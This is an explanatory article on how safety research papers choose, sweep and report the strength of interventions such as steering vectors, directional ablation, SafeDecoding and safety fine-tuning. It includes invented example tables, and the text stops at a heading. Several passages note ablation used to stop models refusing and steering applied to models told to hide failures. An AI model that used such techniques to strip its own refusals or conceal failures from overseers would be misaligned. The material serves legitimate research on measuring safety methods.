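# How Safety Papers Choose and Report the Strength of Their Interventions

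## Intervention strength and what a sweep is

Many methods for making a language model safer change the model, or the way it produces text, by an adjustable amount. The intervention strength is the number that sets the size of that change. Researchers can rarely work out a good value in advance, so they run a sweep, which means repeating the same evaluation at several strengths. They then pick one value and report their main result there. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) write in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that with steering, a popular method, the intended behaviour never appears if the strength is too low, and the model's performance degrades beyond repair if it is too high. The benefit a paper reports therefore depends on the method and also on which strengths the researchers tried and which one they chose.

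### Four ways to change a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. A decoding procedure uses these probabilities to pick the next token, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model computes the scores through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token position. The activations vary with the prompt, but the weights, which determine what each layer computes, stay the same unless someone trains the model further.

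Steering changes the activations while the model runs. It adds a fixed direction, the steering vector v, to the activation h at a chosen layer:

h becomes h + αv

Here α is the strength. At zero nothing changes, and a negative value pushes the opposite way. A common way to compute v is to run the model on texts that show some behaviour and on texts that lack it, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used such vectors against sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated opinion whether or not it is correct. One vector pointed towards sycophancy, so they applied it with a negative α. They applied a positive α to others that pointed towards roles such as Skeptic or Judge.

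Directional ablation removes a direction instead of adding one. With r as a direction of length one, the formula is:

x becomes x − r(r·x)

The product r·x measures how much of r the activation x contains, and the subtraction removes all of it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, used ablation at every layer to stop models from refusing harmless questions such as "how do I kill a Python process?". Ablation can vary in strength even though its formula has no α, because multiplying the subtracted term by a number between 0 and 1 would make the removal partial. Researchers also have to choose which direction to remove and where to remove it.

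Decoding adjustments leave the activations alone and alter the token probabilities. SafeDecoding, which Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, built as a defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training), runs two models side by side. One is the original and the other is a copy with extra training in refusing harmful requests. For each candidate token, the method combines the original's probability p with the copy's probability p′:

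P = p + α(p′ − p)

Suppose the original gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the copy gives them 0.2 and 0.7. At α = 0.5 the combined values are 0.5 and 0.4. At α = 1 they equal the copy's values, and a larger α moves them further in the same direction. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) restates the same rule and mentions a later variant that adjusts α periodically during generation, so that variant has no single strength to report.

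Safety fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. Training proceeds in small steps, each of which lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the trainer wants. Three settings share the role of strength: the learning rate (the size of each step), the number of steps, and the weight λ of a safety term in the loss:

loss = task loss + λ × safety term

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a method for keeping a model safe while a user trains it on a new task. They add a safety term that penalises weight changes in directions likely to undo the model's safety training. They set the learning rate to 0.00005, made ten passes through the training data and fixed λ, the weight of the safety term, at 1. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning, which may itself do a lot of damage, whereas a steering strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged.

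### What researchers measure at each strength

The usual safety measure is the attack success rate, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define as the fraction of attacks that, according to a judge, draw out undesirable behaviour. The judge may be a person, a search for certain phrases, or another language model. The rate also depends on the set of harmful prompts and on whether an attacker gets one attempt or many. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons are apples-to-oranges because choices like these differ. The problem is smaller within one sweep, because the prompts and judge normally stay fixed while the strength changes. Yang and colleagues use a similar measure, the "harmful score", which is the share of unsafe outputs when the model is given malicious instructions it has not seen before.

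A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so papers need to report a second measure with it, such as the over-refusal rate. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) defines this as the share of safe prompts that a model wrongly refuses, in full or in part. Over-refusal tends to increase with intervention strength. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that training a model harder to reject toxic prompts can also make it reject harmless prompts that share a few alarming words with them.

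Researchers also check for general damage to the model. They often have another model rate coherence, meaning whether the text is readable and makes sense, and they run ability tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. KL divergence measures disturbance more directly by comparing the next-token probabilities before and after the change. To compute it, researchers multiply each token's old probability by the logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one, then add up the results. Identical distributions give zero. If a model had only two possible tokens, at 90 and 10 percent, a shift to 70 and 30 would give about 0.12 and a shift to 50 and 50 about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Wang and colleagues discarded any candidate vector that produced a KL divergence above 0.2 on the first token of the answer. This check takes little compute, but it doesn't measure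 disturbance on later tokens.

### The choices behind one reported number

A headline result such as "harmful answers fell from 40 to 5 percent" depends on several separate decisions, and researchers can be careful about some but not others.

A strength of 200 can't be interpreted without knowing how long the vector is and how large the activations are. Kelkar and colleagues gave all their vectors a length of one, but still needed strengths from 500 to 5,000 in either direction for Gemma 2 27B and only 50 to 500 for Qwen 3 32B, whose activations at the chosen layer are smaller. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) avoids this dependence on scale by dividing the size of the added vector by the average size of the layer's activations, which gives strengths from 0.05 to 0.5. Units can differ even within one paper. In *LocUS*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) rescaled each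 variant of their method so that its total push roughly matched that of a plain steering baseline. On one model, a baseline coefficient of 2 became 29.4 for a variant that acts on only 42 attention heads (small components within layers), so the larger number does not mean the push was fifteen times stronger.

The range runs from the smallest to the largest strength tried, and the grid is the list of values within it. A fine grid does not make up for a narrow range. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a two-stage search that tries the whole numbers from 1 to 5, then tries values in steps of 0.1 within half a unit of the best one. However fine its steps, this search can never go above 5.5. A wider range takes more compute, and researchers usually have to choose the layer as well as the strength. The *Typhoon* search tried 8 strengths at each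 of 28 layers, for 224 configurations. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) tests whether geometric measurements of the activations, which take little compute, can shrink that kind of search.

The selection rule is the criterion and the data researchers use to pick the operating point, the single setting of the headline result. The two-stage search just described picks the setting with the strongest expression of the desired trait among those with average coherence of at least 75. This criterion is clear, but the coarse search uses only five questions for each combination, so chance could easily decide between neighbouring values.

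A paper that picks the strength and reports the gain on the same questions will usually overstate the gain, because the best of several noisy results is usually best partly by luck. The standard remedy is to choose settings on validation data and measure the final result on separate test data. Tallini and colleagues selected their strength this way. So did Kelkar and colleagues, who split their questions in half, tuned on one half, and repeated the tuning over five random splits to choose a value. Their separation was imperfect, since by their own reconstruction 18 to 22 of the 150 test questions in each run were also used for tuning in some other run.

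Kelkar and colleagues chose the strength at which a vector's effect differed most from that of random vectors, in the expected direction, regardless of whether the output had broken down. For most vectors this did no visible harm. But for the Pacifist role on Qwen, they seem to have ended up with +500, the highest strength in the grid, where the model produced loops of "the truth that is the truth". They noticed this and left the result out of their main comparison. It is a small case of edge selection, in which the chosen value is the largest or smallest one tried and the best value may lie elsewhere. Here the best value was probably a lower strength that the rule had passed over.

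Last, researchers decide which results to print. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives only the strongest steering result for each model in its main text, but an appendix shows strengths of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 at three layers per model. Readers can therefore compare the strongest result with those at nearby settings. In one transfer test, the curve for the model OLMo-2 had an isolated spike at strength 0.5 at one layer, and printing only that spike would have given a very different impression.

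### An invented sweep

The following numbers are invented. A research team tests a safety method at five strengths. At each strength, it records the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, the share of answers that are readable, and the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

| Strength | Harmful answers (%) | Readable answers (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
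|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 98 | 65 |
| 1 | 30 | 97 | 65 |
| 2 | 14 | 93 | 63 |
| 4 | 5 | 61 | 51 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 26 |

Suppose the team had tested strengths only up to 2. Its paper would correctly report that harmful answers fell from 40 to 14 percent, while readability fell by five points and accuracy by two. A strength of 2 is a sensible setting, but the harmful rate is still dropping quickly there, so a reader would naturally guess that 4 works better still. The paper would have no results showing that more than a third of the answers become unreadable at 4. If the team had stopped at 1, the same method would have looked weak.

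Now suppose the team ran the whole sweep but reported only the result at strength 4. If it gave just the harmful rate, a reader would see a fall from 40 to 5 percent and think the method was excellent. If it gave all three columns for that row, the reader would make the opposite mistake and conclude that the method wrecks the model, without seeing that strength 2 achieves most of the gain and leaves 93 percent of answers readable.

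Printing every row shows the tradeoff between reducing harmful answers and keeping the model usable. Raising the strength from 0 to 2 cuts harmful answers by 26 points with very little loss of readability or accuracy. Raising it from 2 to 4 cuts them by another 9 points but lowers readability by 32 points and accuracy by 12. The zero rate of harmful answers at strength 8 has no value, because almost nothing the model writes there is readable and its exam score is about what guessing would give. The same thing happens in real sweeps. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports attacks that failed at high strengths only because the output had degenerated.

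The full table also shows how much the chosen strength depends on the selection rule. Choosing the strength with the lowest harmful rate gives 8. Also requiring at least 60 percent of answers to stay readable changes the choice to 4, and raising that floor to 90 percent changes it to 2. The usable range, meaning the strengths at which the method has its intended effect while quality and abilities stay above a stated floor, also depends on the floors chosen. With floors of 90 percent for readability and 60 percent for accuracy, the range includes 1 and 2 and ends somewhere between 2 and 4. The team would need another run to find out where, and a test at 3 would be far more useful than one at 16.

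A short sweep can still give an accurate picture. When Yang and colleagues raised λ from zero, the harmful score fell while accuracy stayed stable until λ passed 10, and they recommend anything between 0.1 and 10. A team that had tried only 0.5, 1 and 2 would probably have reported much the same result. In the invented table, however, doubling the strength once more turns a good result into a bad one. A reader can't tell from a short list of values alone which of these situations a paper is in. The question for published safety work is therefore when a narrow or partly reported sweep misleads readers about whether a method works or about its side effects.

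## What happens to a model as steering gets stronger

A short sweep can mislead readers if the curve changes course between or beyond the values tried. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the curves for a very simple language model and then looked for them in eleven real ones. As the steering strength α rises, most individual words become more likely and then less likely, while the target concept as a whole keeps becoming more likely. The damage barely grows at first and climbs later. A result at one strength gives only one point on each curve, so readers can't tell from it how the curve continues.

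### A model simple enough to solve

Taimeskhanov and colleagues divide the vocabulary into equal-sized concepts that share no tokens, such as lowercase letters, capitals and Greek letters. Each context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token may come from another. A token's probability of coming next depends only on whether the context belongs to the same concept as the token, and is higher when it does.

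The model has no layers. It stores a list of numbers for each context, and one matrix turns that list into token scores. The authors assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities match the data exactly. The steering vector is again the difference between two averages, one over the lists for contexts that belong to the target concept and one over the lists for an equal number of contexts that don't.

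Real contexts mix concepts, and an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed set of words, as the authors acknowledge. In return for these simplifications they get an exact formula for the probability of token z after steering:

p_α(z) = p(z) × exp(α M(z)) / S

Here p(z) is the token's probability in the same context without steering, and S is the sum of p(z) × exp(α M(z)) over all tokens, which makes the steered probabilities add up to one. M(z) is the token's log-odds, calculated as its average log-probability over the positive contexts minus its average log-probability over the negative contexts. It is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. Each unit of strength therefore multiplies a token's probability by a fixed factor, exp(M(z)), before the division by S.

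The numbers in this example are invented. The context is sad, and the vector points from sad contexts to joyful ones. Before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, each unit of strength multiplies the probability of "ecstatic" by 20 and that of "happy" by 6, leaves that of "table" unchanged, and divides that of "gloomy" by 5.4. The last column shows the rise in cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is the average negative log probability the model gave to the actual next token.

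| Strength | ecstatic (%) | happy (%) | table (%) | gloomy (%) | Both joyful words (%) | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 40 | 54 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 15 | 50 | 29 | 21 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 64 | 29 | 6 | 0 | 93 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10.6 |

### Words peak while the concept keeps rising

"Happy" is a joyful word, and steering towards joy still ends up suppressing it. The slope of a token's probability explains why:

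slope = p_α(z) × (M(z) − average M)

The average M is taken over all tokens, weighted by their current steered probabilities. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so the average climbs steadily as α grows. A token's probability rises while its M is above the average, peaks when the two are equal, and then falls. "Happy" peaks at about 36 percent near a strength of 1.4, then loses probability to "ecstatic".

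Tokens outside the target concept have lower M, so they peak earlier. "Table" peaks near 0.5. Some off-target tokens peak at a negative strength, so any push towards the target lowers them. The only tokens that never peak are those with the highest M, which keep rising, and those with the lowest, which keep falling.

Adding up the tokens of the target concept gives a smoother curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues state it for the average change per token, but it is easier to read for the total probability F of the target concept:

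F(α) = ½ × [1 + tanh((r + ν(α)) / 2)]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The constant r is log(F(0) / (1 − F(0))), which measures how likely the concept was before steering. The term ν(α) adds up the gap between the average M inside the concept and the average M outside it, from strength zero to α. This gap changes with strength, so the S can be stretched or lopsided, but the target concept's curve never falls. Most other concepts become less likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that a concept with neither the highest nor the lowest M returns to its unsteered value at extreme strengths, but their formula and proof show that its probability goes to zero.

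In the table, raising the strength from 2 to 4 increases the share of joyful words by only seven percentage points, while "ecstatic" goes from 64 to 96 percent. An evaluation that counted joyful words would show a small improvement, even though the model would be writing "ecstatic" nearly every time.

### The cost starts flat

Near zero, the loss grows with the square of the strength:

added loss ≈ ½ × V × α²

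V is the variance of M over the possible next tokens, averaged over contexts in proportion to how often each occurs. The formula has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model is at a minimum of its loss, where a small step in any direction barely changes the loss. In the invented example, a strength of 0.1 raises the share of joyful words from 6 to about 8 percent and adds 0.006 to the loss. At 0.5, the increase in joyful words is about eight times larger and the added loss is nearly thirty times larger.

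Two years earlier, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, had found much the same shape from different assumptions. They suppose that the vector shifts the last layer in a way that separates good answers from bad ones by a margin Δ. Behaviour B, which runs from −1 (always bad) to 1 (always good), then obeys

B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

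where r is the strength, B₀ the behaviour without steering, and λ a constant that converts strength into movement at the last layer. For unrelated questions they treat the vector as random noise on the leading candidate answers. Under that assumption, their upper limit on the probability of a correct answer falls with r² near zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues present their result as, to their knowledge, the first theoretical account of how a performance measure varies with steering strength, which overlooks this one. But the agreement helps their case, since a flat start that follows from two rather different sets of assumptions is less likely to be an artefact of either.

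### Very large strengths

The toy model lacks the normalisation steps that real models use to rescale activations to a standard size. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore treat extreme strengths separately, for a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models:

scores = W × LN(h + αv + R(α))

The sum h + αv is the steered activation as before, R(α) is everything that later layers add, LN is the normalisation and W is the matrix that produces token scores. Each later layer normalises its input, so R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes. Eventually αv swamps the other two terms, and after normalisation only its direction remains:

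scores → W × LN(v)

The prompt affected the output only through h and R(α), and neither remains in this expression. The model therefore gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the user wrote, and the loss levels off because stronger steering can't remove any more information about the prompt. At a strength of 200, steering towards joy put "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the ten most likely tokens, and steering towards mathematics put "algebra" and "Pythagorean" among them.

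The loss curve is therefore flat in two ranges, at steering strengths near zero and at very large ones. A sweep confined to the second range would give nearly identical results, which a careless reader could mistake for robustness.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested models ranging from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, along with versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They steered the models towards twelve concepts, including evil, joy, lying and sycophancy. They used Gemma 3 12B to generate 500 texts expressing each concept. In the main experiments, the negative set was 500 texts generated by the model being tested from an empty prompt.

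The probabilities of single tokens rose and fell as predicted in nearly every setting, even with vectors built from ten texts on each side. Steering at early layers gave a weaker match, and the tokens that became most likely there often had little to do with the concept. The authors plotted the eight most likely tokens at the far end of the sweep, so for positive strengths their plots mostly leave out the ordinary words that steering makes less likely. Loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero in every model and levelled off at large strengths. Accuracy on the MMLU exam fell as they steered harder towards evil.

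The predicted S-curve for the whole concept was less well supported. At each strength, the authors sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and used Gemma 3 12B to classify whether the concept was present. In their appendix, they describe the prediction as partially verified, "more often true than false". Llama 2 behaved less consistently than other models, early layers were erratic, and lying gave messier curves than joy. At some layers and strengths, the most likely next token was a dash or a full stop, so the text became incoherent without expressing the concept.

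When the authors steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured presence of evil rose, dipped and rose again, largely because of the judge's errors. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Most of this early spike disappeared after the authors gave the judge examples of near misses that should not count. Stopping the sweep at the first peak would therefore have meant choosing a strength at which the model was gloomy rather than evil.

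The judge also had instructions to accept any word linked to the concept, even in nonsensical text, so its curve can keep rising long after the output has become useless. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, applied a stricter test to 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, counting an answer as a success only if it was coherent and expressed the concept. As steering got stronger, the success rate rose and then fell in every model and with both steering methods. Across all concepts, prompts and strengths, only 11 to 23 percent of answers succeeded, depending on the model and method.

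### What follows for a sweep

Steering at small strengths seems to do almost no harm, because the benefit grows from the start while the harm barely grows at first. A sweep that stops there, like the invented one that ended at a strength of 2, makes it look as if the next increase would also help while doing little harm.

A sweep that stops at low strengths can also make an effective vector look useless. Behaviour that starts near the bottom of an S-curve hardly changes at first, and Wolf and colleagues point out that behaviour very close to −1 needs substantial steering before it changes. Small early changes are also hard to detect by sampling. If steering raises a word's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a few hundred sampled answers will almost certainly not contain it.

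The best strength also varies from prompt to prompt. A token's probability peaks when the average M rises to match the token's own M, and this happens at a lower strength if the context already leans towards the target, because the average starts higher. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) turns this into an impossibility result for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Each example has its own threshold, the strength needed to reach a desired level of the behaviour. If the highest threshold exceeds the largest strength that keeps all outputs coherent, no constant strength can work for every example. Examples that already lean towards the behaviour overshoot the desired level and are the first to become incoherent.

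Fan and colleagues found that the window of successful strengths varied greatly in position and width between concepts, and less between prompts. Averaging over many prompts hides these differences, and the strength with the best average may suit few of the prompts. Some researchers therefore vary the strength. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) adjusts it for each input and layer, so that steering is strong only when needed. A sweep on one set of prompts can't show how well a fixed strength transfers to new contexts, which has to be measured separately.

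For choosing a fixed strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest two steps:

1. Find α*, the largest strength before clear degeneration, and search only between 0 and α*. Signs of degeneration include probability piling up on a few tokens and output that no longer depends on the prompt.
2. Within that range, pick the strength with the most of the target concept, subject to a quality budget such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

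The first step determines how far a sweep should extend. Researchers can't locate α* without raising the strength until the output visibly breaks, so a sweep in which every setting still works has not reached the upper end. The second step requires more judgement than it seems to. If the concept always rises with strength, as the theory predicts, the procedure always selects the largest strength the budget allows, so setting the budget determines the strength, just as setting a readability floor would. The authors propose the procedure in their conclusion and don't test it against an ordinary grid search.

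*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) uses a similar rule. For each model, the paper tests a list of strengths and keeps the strongest one at which at least 75 percent of the outputs pass an automatic check for very short, repetitive or monotonous text. The activations must also have moved measurably in the intended direction. If no strength meets that second condition, the paper uses the strongest one that passes the text check. This rule selects a strength close to breakdown by design, so a slightly looser check or a finer grid could change which strength is chosen.

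### Anthropic's study of social bias

The idea that steering works within a moderate range predates most of this theory. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features, which are directions in the model's activations that a separate network had learned to identify and that seemed to correspond to recognisable topics. Most of the features concerned social bias or politics. The paper tested nine steering factors from −20 to 20, a range it called arbitrary.

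For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU held up best at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, gave a similar range. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) shows how the model responded to a request to complete a sentence about a nurse as researchers turned up a feature for awareness of gender bias. With no steering, the model offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it offered one, with "she", and commented on the history of the profession. At 12, it ignored the sentence and talked about men in elementary teaching.

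Steering within the range from −5 to 5 changed behaviour, though not always the intended behaviour. Turning the gender-bias feature up from −5 to 5 raised measured gender bias by 10 percent and age bias by 13 percent. An anti-abortion feature moved answers about immigration by 21.6 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for a feature about immigration. A feature for multiple perspectives did better, cutting the age-bias score by 17 percent at a factor of 5 without much harm to accuracy.

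The "sweet spot" was a range in which capability loss was tolerable, but steering within it could still have many side effects. The researchers drew only ten samples per question, which made small changes hard to detect, and they tested nine values over so wide a range that the edges are known only roughly. Anthropic found that all 29 features shared a range, while the windows in Fan and colleagues' data varied. Both findings can be true because Anthropic located its range by exam accuracy alone, while Fan and colleagues also required the concept to appear. Different vectors could well start doing damage at similar strengths but start producing the concept at very different ones.

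A follow-up on a smaller model, Phi-3 Mini, fits that reading. *Steering Language Model Refusal* (2024) reports that steering a refusal feature lowered scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning, and that steering an unrelated feature lowered them about as much. We would expect this if the vector acts as random noise on unrelated questions, as Wolf and colleagues propose.

### A strength setting that acts like a switch

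Raising a strength setting can also stop having any effect. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) make models follow instructions more closely by changing attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the current one. Every earlier token has a key, a list of numbers that the model compares with the current token to get a score. The model then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. They multiply the keys of the instruction's tokens by a factor, where 1 means no change.

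They measured how far the model's internal representations moved as they raised this factor. The movement levelled off almost at once, and they compare the factor to an on/off switch. It probably levelled off because multiplying the scores by a large number exaggerates the differences between them until a few tokens hold practically all the weight, leaving almost none to shift.

Accuracy stayed stable from a factor of 10 to 100,000, but those settings differ in little except the number, so this is not strong evidence of robustness. Kang and Kim also ran a filter during this test that rejects implausible tokens, which probably helped keep accuracy stable. The direct measurement of the representations is better evidence.

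The strength of DIRECTER depends mainly on how many layers it steers. With a fixed number of layers and no filter, steering one or two gave a slight improvement, and steering more caused a steep decline. The full method chooses the number separately for each token. It first steers all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and accepts the result if the unsteered model gave the new top token at least half the probability of its own top token. Otherwise, it halves the number of layers and tries again, down to none. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 77.5 percent without steering to 81.8 percent. If the paper had varied only the scaling factor, the curve would have been flat, and readers could have wrongly concluded that steering strength made little difference.

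### Where the theory stops

The theorems cover only adding the difference between two averages to the activations. They don't cover Kang and Kim's scaling, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave learned features like Anthropic's to future work. Some evidence suggests that the broad pattern extends beyond these cases. *Why Steering Works* (2026) compares several methods and finds that stronger control consistently raises the model's preference for the target concept and lowers its ability to produce coherent, valid answers. But strength values aren't comparable across methods. On two of Fan and colleagues' models, a vector from a trained classifier needed roughly 20 times the strength of a difference between averages for a comparable effect.

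The formulas have a bigger gap when it comes to long answers, because they describe the next token in a fixed context, while during generation each steered token becomes part of the context for the next. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) warns that the effect of steering can accumulate over tokens until the activations drift far from natural ones and the text starts to repeat itself. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) gives the example "Since Since Since" and proposes a strength that starts high and decays during the answer.

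This build-up doesn't always happen. *VERS* (2026) added a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer, mostly on grade-school mathematics problems. The effect did not fade over the answer, and repetition went down. The paper suggests that the edits may not have added up because only 3 to 5 percent of the tokens were paragraph breaks. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) finds that steering just the start of an answer, often a single token, keeps much of the effect and preserves general abilities better. It is not yet known how the effect persists after the steering stops. In a sweep, the number of steered tokens is a second strength setting, and a value of α that works at every paragraph break may be far too large at every token.

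The theory also assumes that concepts don't overlap. In the toy model, no token outside the target concept has a positive M, so an unrelated concept can't keep rising alongside the target. But steering Anthropic's gender-bias feature also raised age bias, and steering an anti-abortion feature shifted answers on immigration. Taimeskhanov and colleagues accept that concepts entangled in a real model's activations can move together, but their formulas can't predict which ones will, or at what strength. Researchers have to measure these side effects across the sweep, including where accuracy still looks fine.

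## Choosing the range for a steering vector, and how papers have chosen it

A good sweep runs from strengths that do almost nothing to strengths that break the output. Nobody knows in advance where those lie for a new model and vector. Borrowing a range from an earlier paper works only if the number means the same thing in both papers, and in steering it often doesn't.

### What a strength of 2 means

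Steering adds αv to an activation h, so the size of the push is α times the length of v. How much this disturbs the model depends on how long h is. The fraction

f = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

compares the two, with double bars standing for length. In this invented example, researchers add one vector of length 5 in three places.

| Place | Length of activation | Size of push at α = 2 | Fraction f | α needed for f = 10% |
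|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, early layer | 50 | 10 | 20% | 1 |
| Small model, late layer | 200 | 10 | 5% | 4 |
| Large model | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 20 |

At α = 2, the push is strong in the first row and probably too weak to notice in the last. The fraction also determines how far the activation turns. If v is at right angles to h, a fraction of 0.1 turns h by about 6 degrees, 0.5 by 27 degrees and 1 by 45 degrees. Later layers rescale their inputs to a standard size, so the change in direction probably matters more than the added length.

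Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, set strength this way, as a fraction of the length of each token's own activation. The *Typhoon* search used the layer's average length instead. The two methods should nearly agree at any one layer, judging by measurements in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), which compared the length of the last token's activation across prompts from a truthfulness test. In four models, the standard deviation was only 2.5 to 7.3 percent of the layer's mean. Authors who prefer raw strengths could therefore let readers convert them to fractions by printing one average length per layer, though lengths may vary more at other token positions.

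Vectors for the same model and layer can also differ in length. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) computed one vector per personality trait for Llama 3.2 3B. The longest was 2.8 times the length of the shortest at layer 7, and 1.4 times at layer 14. At layer 7, the same α would therefore change the activations almost three times as much for one trait as for another.

They also tested the same strength at different layers. They tuned the strength of contrastive activation addition (CAA), the standard method of adding a difference between averages, on Llama 3.1 8B, then kept it fixed while varying the injection point from layer 4 to layer 28. The score for the target traits was 0.7 out of 10 at layers 4 and 28, and 6.1 at layer 16. But at layer 16 coherence was only 50 out of 100, and the output was largely gibberish.

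### Measuring the push against the behaviour

Expressing a steering vector's strength as a fraction of the activation's length measures the relative size of the push, but not how far it moves the activation towards the desired behaviour. For example, if honest and dishonest activations lie 6 units apart and the activation is 200 units long, a 10 percent push is 20 units, more than three times the gap.

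In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried to restore honesty in models whose system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) told them to hide their failures, and compassion in models told to be dismissive. In their simplest method, a strength of 1 moves each activation by the distance between the average good and the average bad activation along the steering direction.

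Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, use much the same unit. They build vectors from a model's own right and wrong answers on a training set, and multiply the raw difference between the two average activations by the chosen strength. A strength of about 1 worked best on most of their behaviour tasks, whatever the length of the vector, but this default doesn't carry over to other work. The best strengths for Herbster and colleagues' simplest method on Llama 3.3 70B were 4 for honesty and 2 for compassion.

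Herbster and colleagues also test two methods that steer a token only when a classifier puts it on the wrong side of the boundary between good and bad activations. The first moves the token to a target α standard deviations beyond the average good activation. The second reflects the token across the boundary and uses α to scale the jump. A strength of 1 gives the exact mirror image, while 4 puts the token seven times as far past the boundary as it was short of it. So within one paper, "4" can mean four gaps, four standard deviations or a sevenfold overshoot. Even a strength of 0 has an effect in the first method, where it moves every token on the wrong side of the boundary to the average good activation.

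Which tokens are steered matters just as much. At layer 26 with a strength of 4, the simplest method raised honesty from 24 to 75 out of 100 when it steered both the prompt and the response, but only to 38 when it steered the response alone.

### ORBIT's sweep in multiples of a calibrated value

Another approach is to find a working strength for each method, define it as 1×, and test multiples of it. Ghasemi and colleagues did this from 0.25× to 4×. They compared their own method, ORBIT, with CAA and with K-Steering, which follows the gradient of a trained classifier. ORBIT steers several traits at once by rotating the activation within a space built from the trait vectors, which leaves the activation's length unchanged. It can then add an extra push called the boost.

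On Llama 3.1 8B, with humour and sycophancy as the target traits, CAA's trait score peaked at 2×, but its coherence fell from 92 to 73. ORBIT's coherence stayed at 89 or above up to 4×, while its trait score rose to 2.8 out of 10. K-Steering had little effect at any multiple, and the text gives no coherence figure for it. Readers who saw only this test would conclude that ORBIT stays coherent throughout the range.

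A second sweep, on Qwen 2.5 7B and averaged over all pairs of traits, shows it breaking.

| Multiple | ORBIT, trait score | ORBIT, coherence | CAA, trait score | CAA, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.43 | 86.2 | 2.13 | 92.9 |
| 0.25 | 2.78 | 85.0 | 2.15 | 92.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.99 | 85.5 | 2.16 | 90.1 |
| 1 | 3.51 | 82.2 | 2.02 | 45.8 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 56.6 | 1.90 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 4.07 | 30.5 | 0.14 | 0.0 |

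Ghasemi and colleagues describe ORBIT as having "a wide, stable operating range". Judging by these numbers, that description is fair up to 1× and wrong above it. CAA does worse, and a lower strength would not have helped, because its trait scores at 0.25× and 0.5× are barely above its score at zero.

The multiple scales the whole intervention for CAA, but in the table it scales only ORBIT's boost, so the row for zero already includes the full rotation.

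The base value is also unclear, so readers can't convert the multiples into any other measure of strength. CAA's coherence at 1× is 45.8 in the table, but the paper's main results give 83.9 for CAA on the same model and benchmark, also with pairs of traits. The two experiments seem to have used different settings.

For the main results, the base for CAA and K-Steering came from a binary search between 1 and 32 for the largest strength that kept coherence above a floor of 50, with a 5 percent tolerance. Each of the eight steps tests the middle of the remaining range and discards the half that can't contain the answer. This narrows the answer to a range about 0.12 wide, far finer than a grid of eight values would. The search relies on coherence falling steadily as strength rises, and it doesn't use the trait score, which might peak at a lower strength. The floor is lenient, because the judge's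 instructions describe a score of 50 as "partly understandable but confused/rambling".

### How AxBench picks a strength

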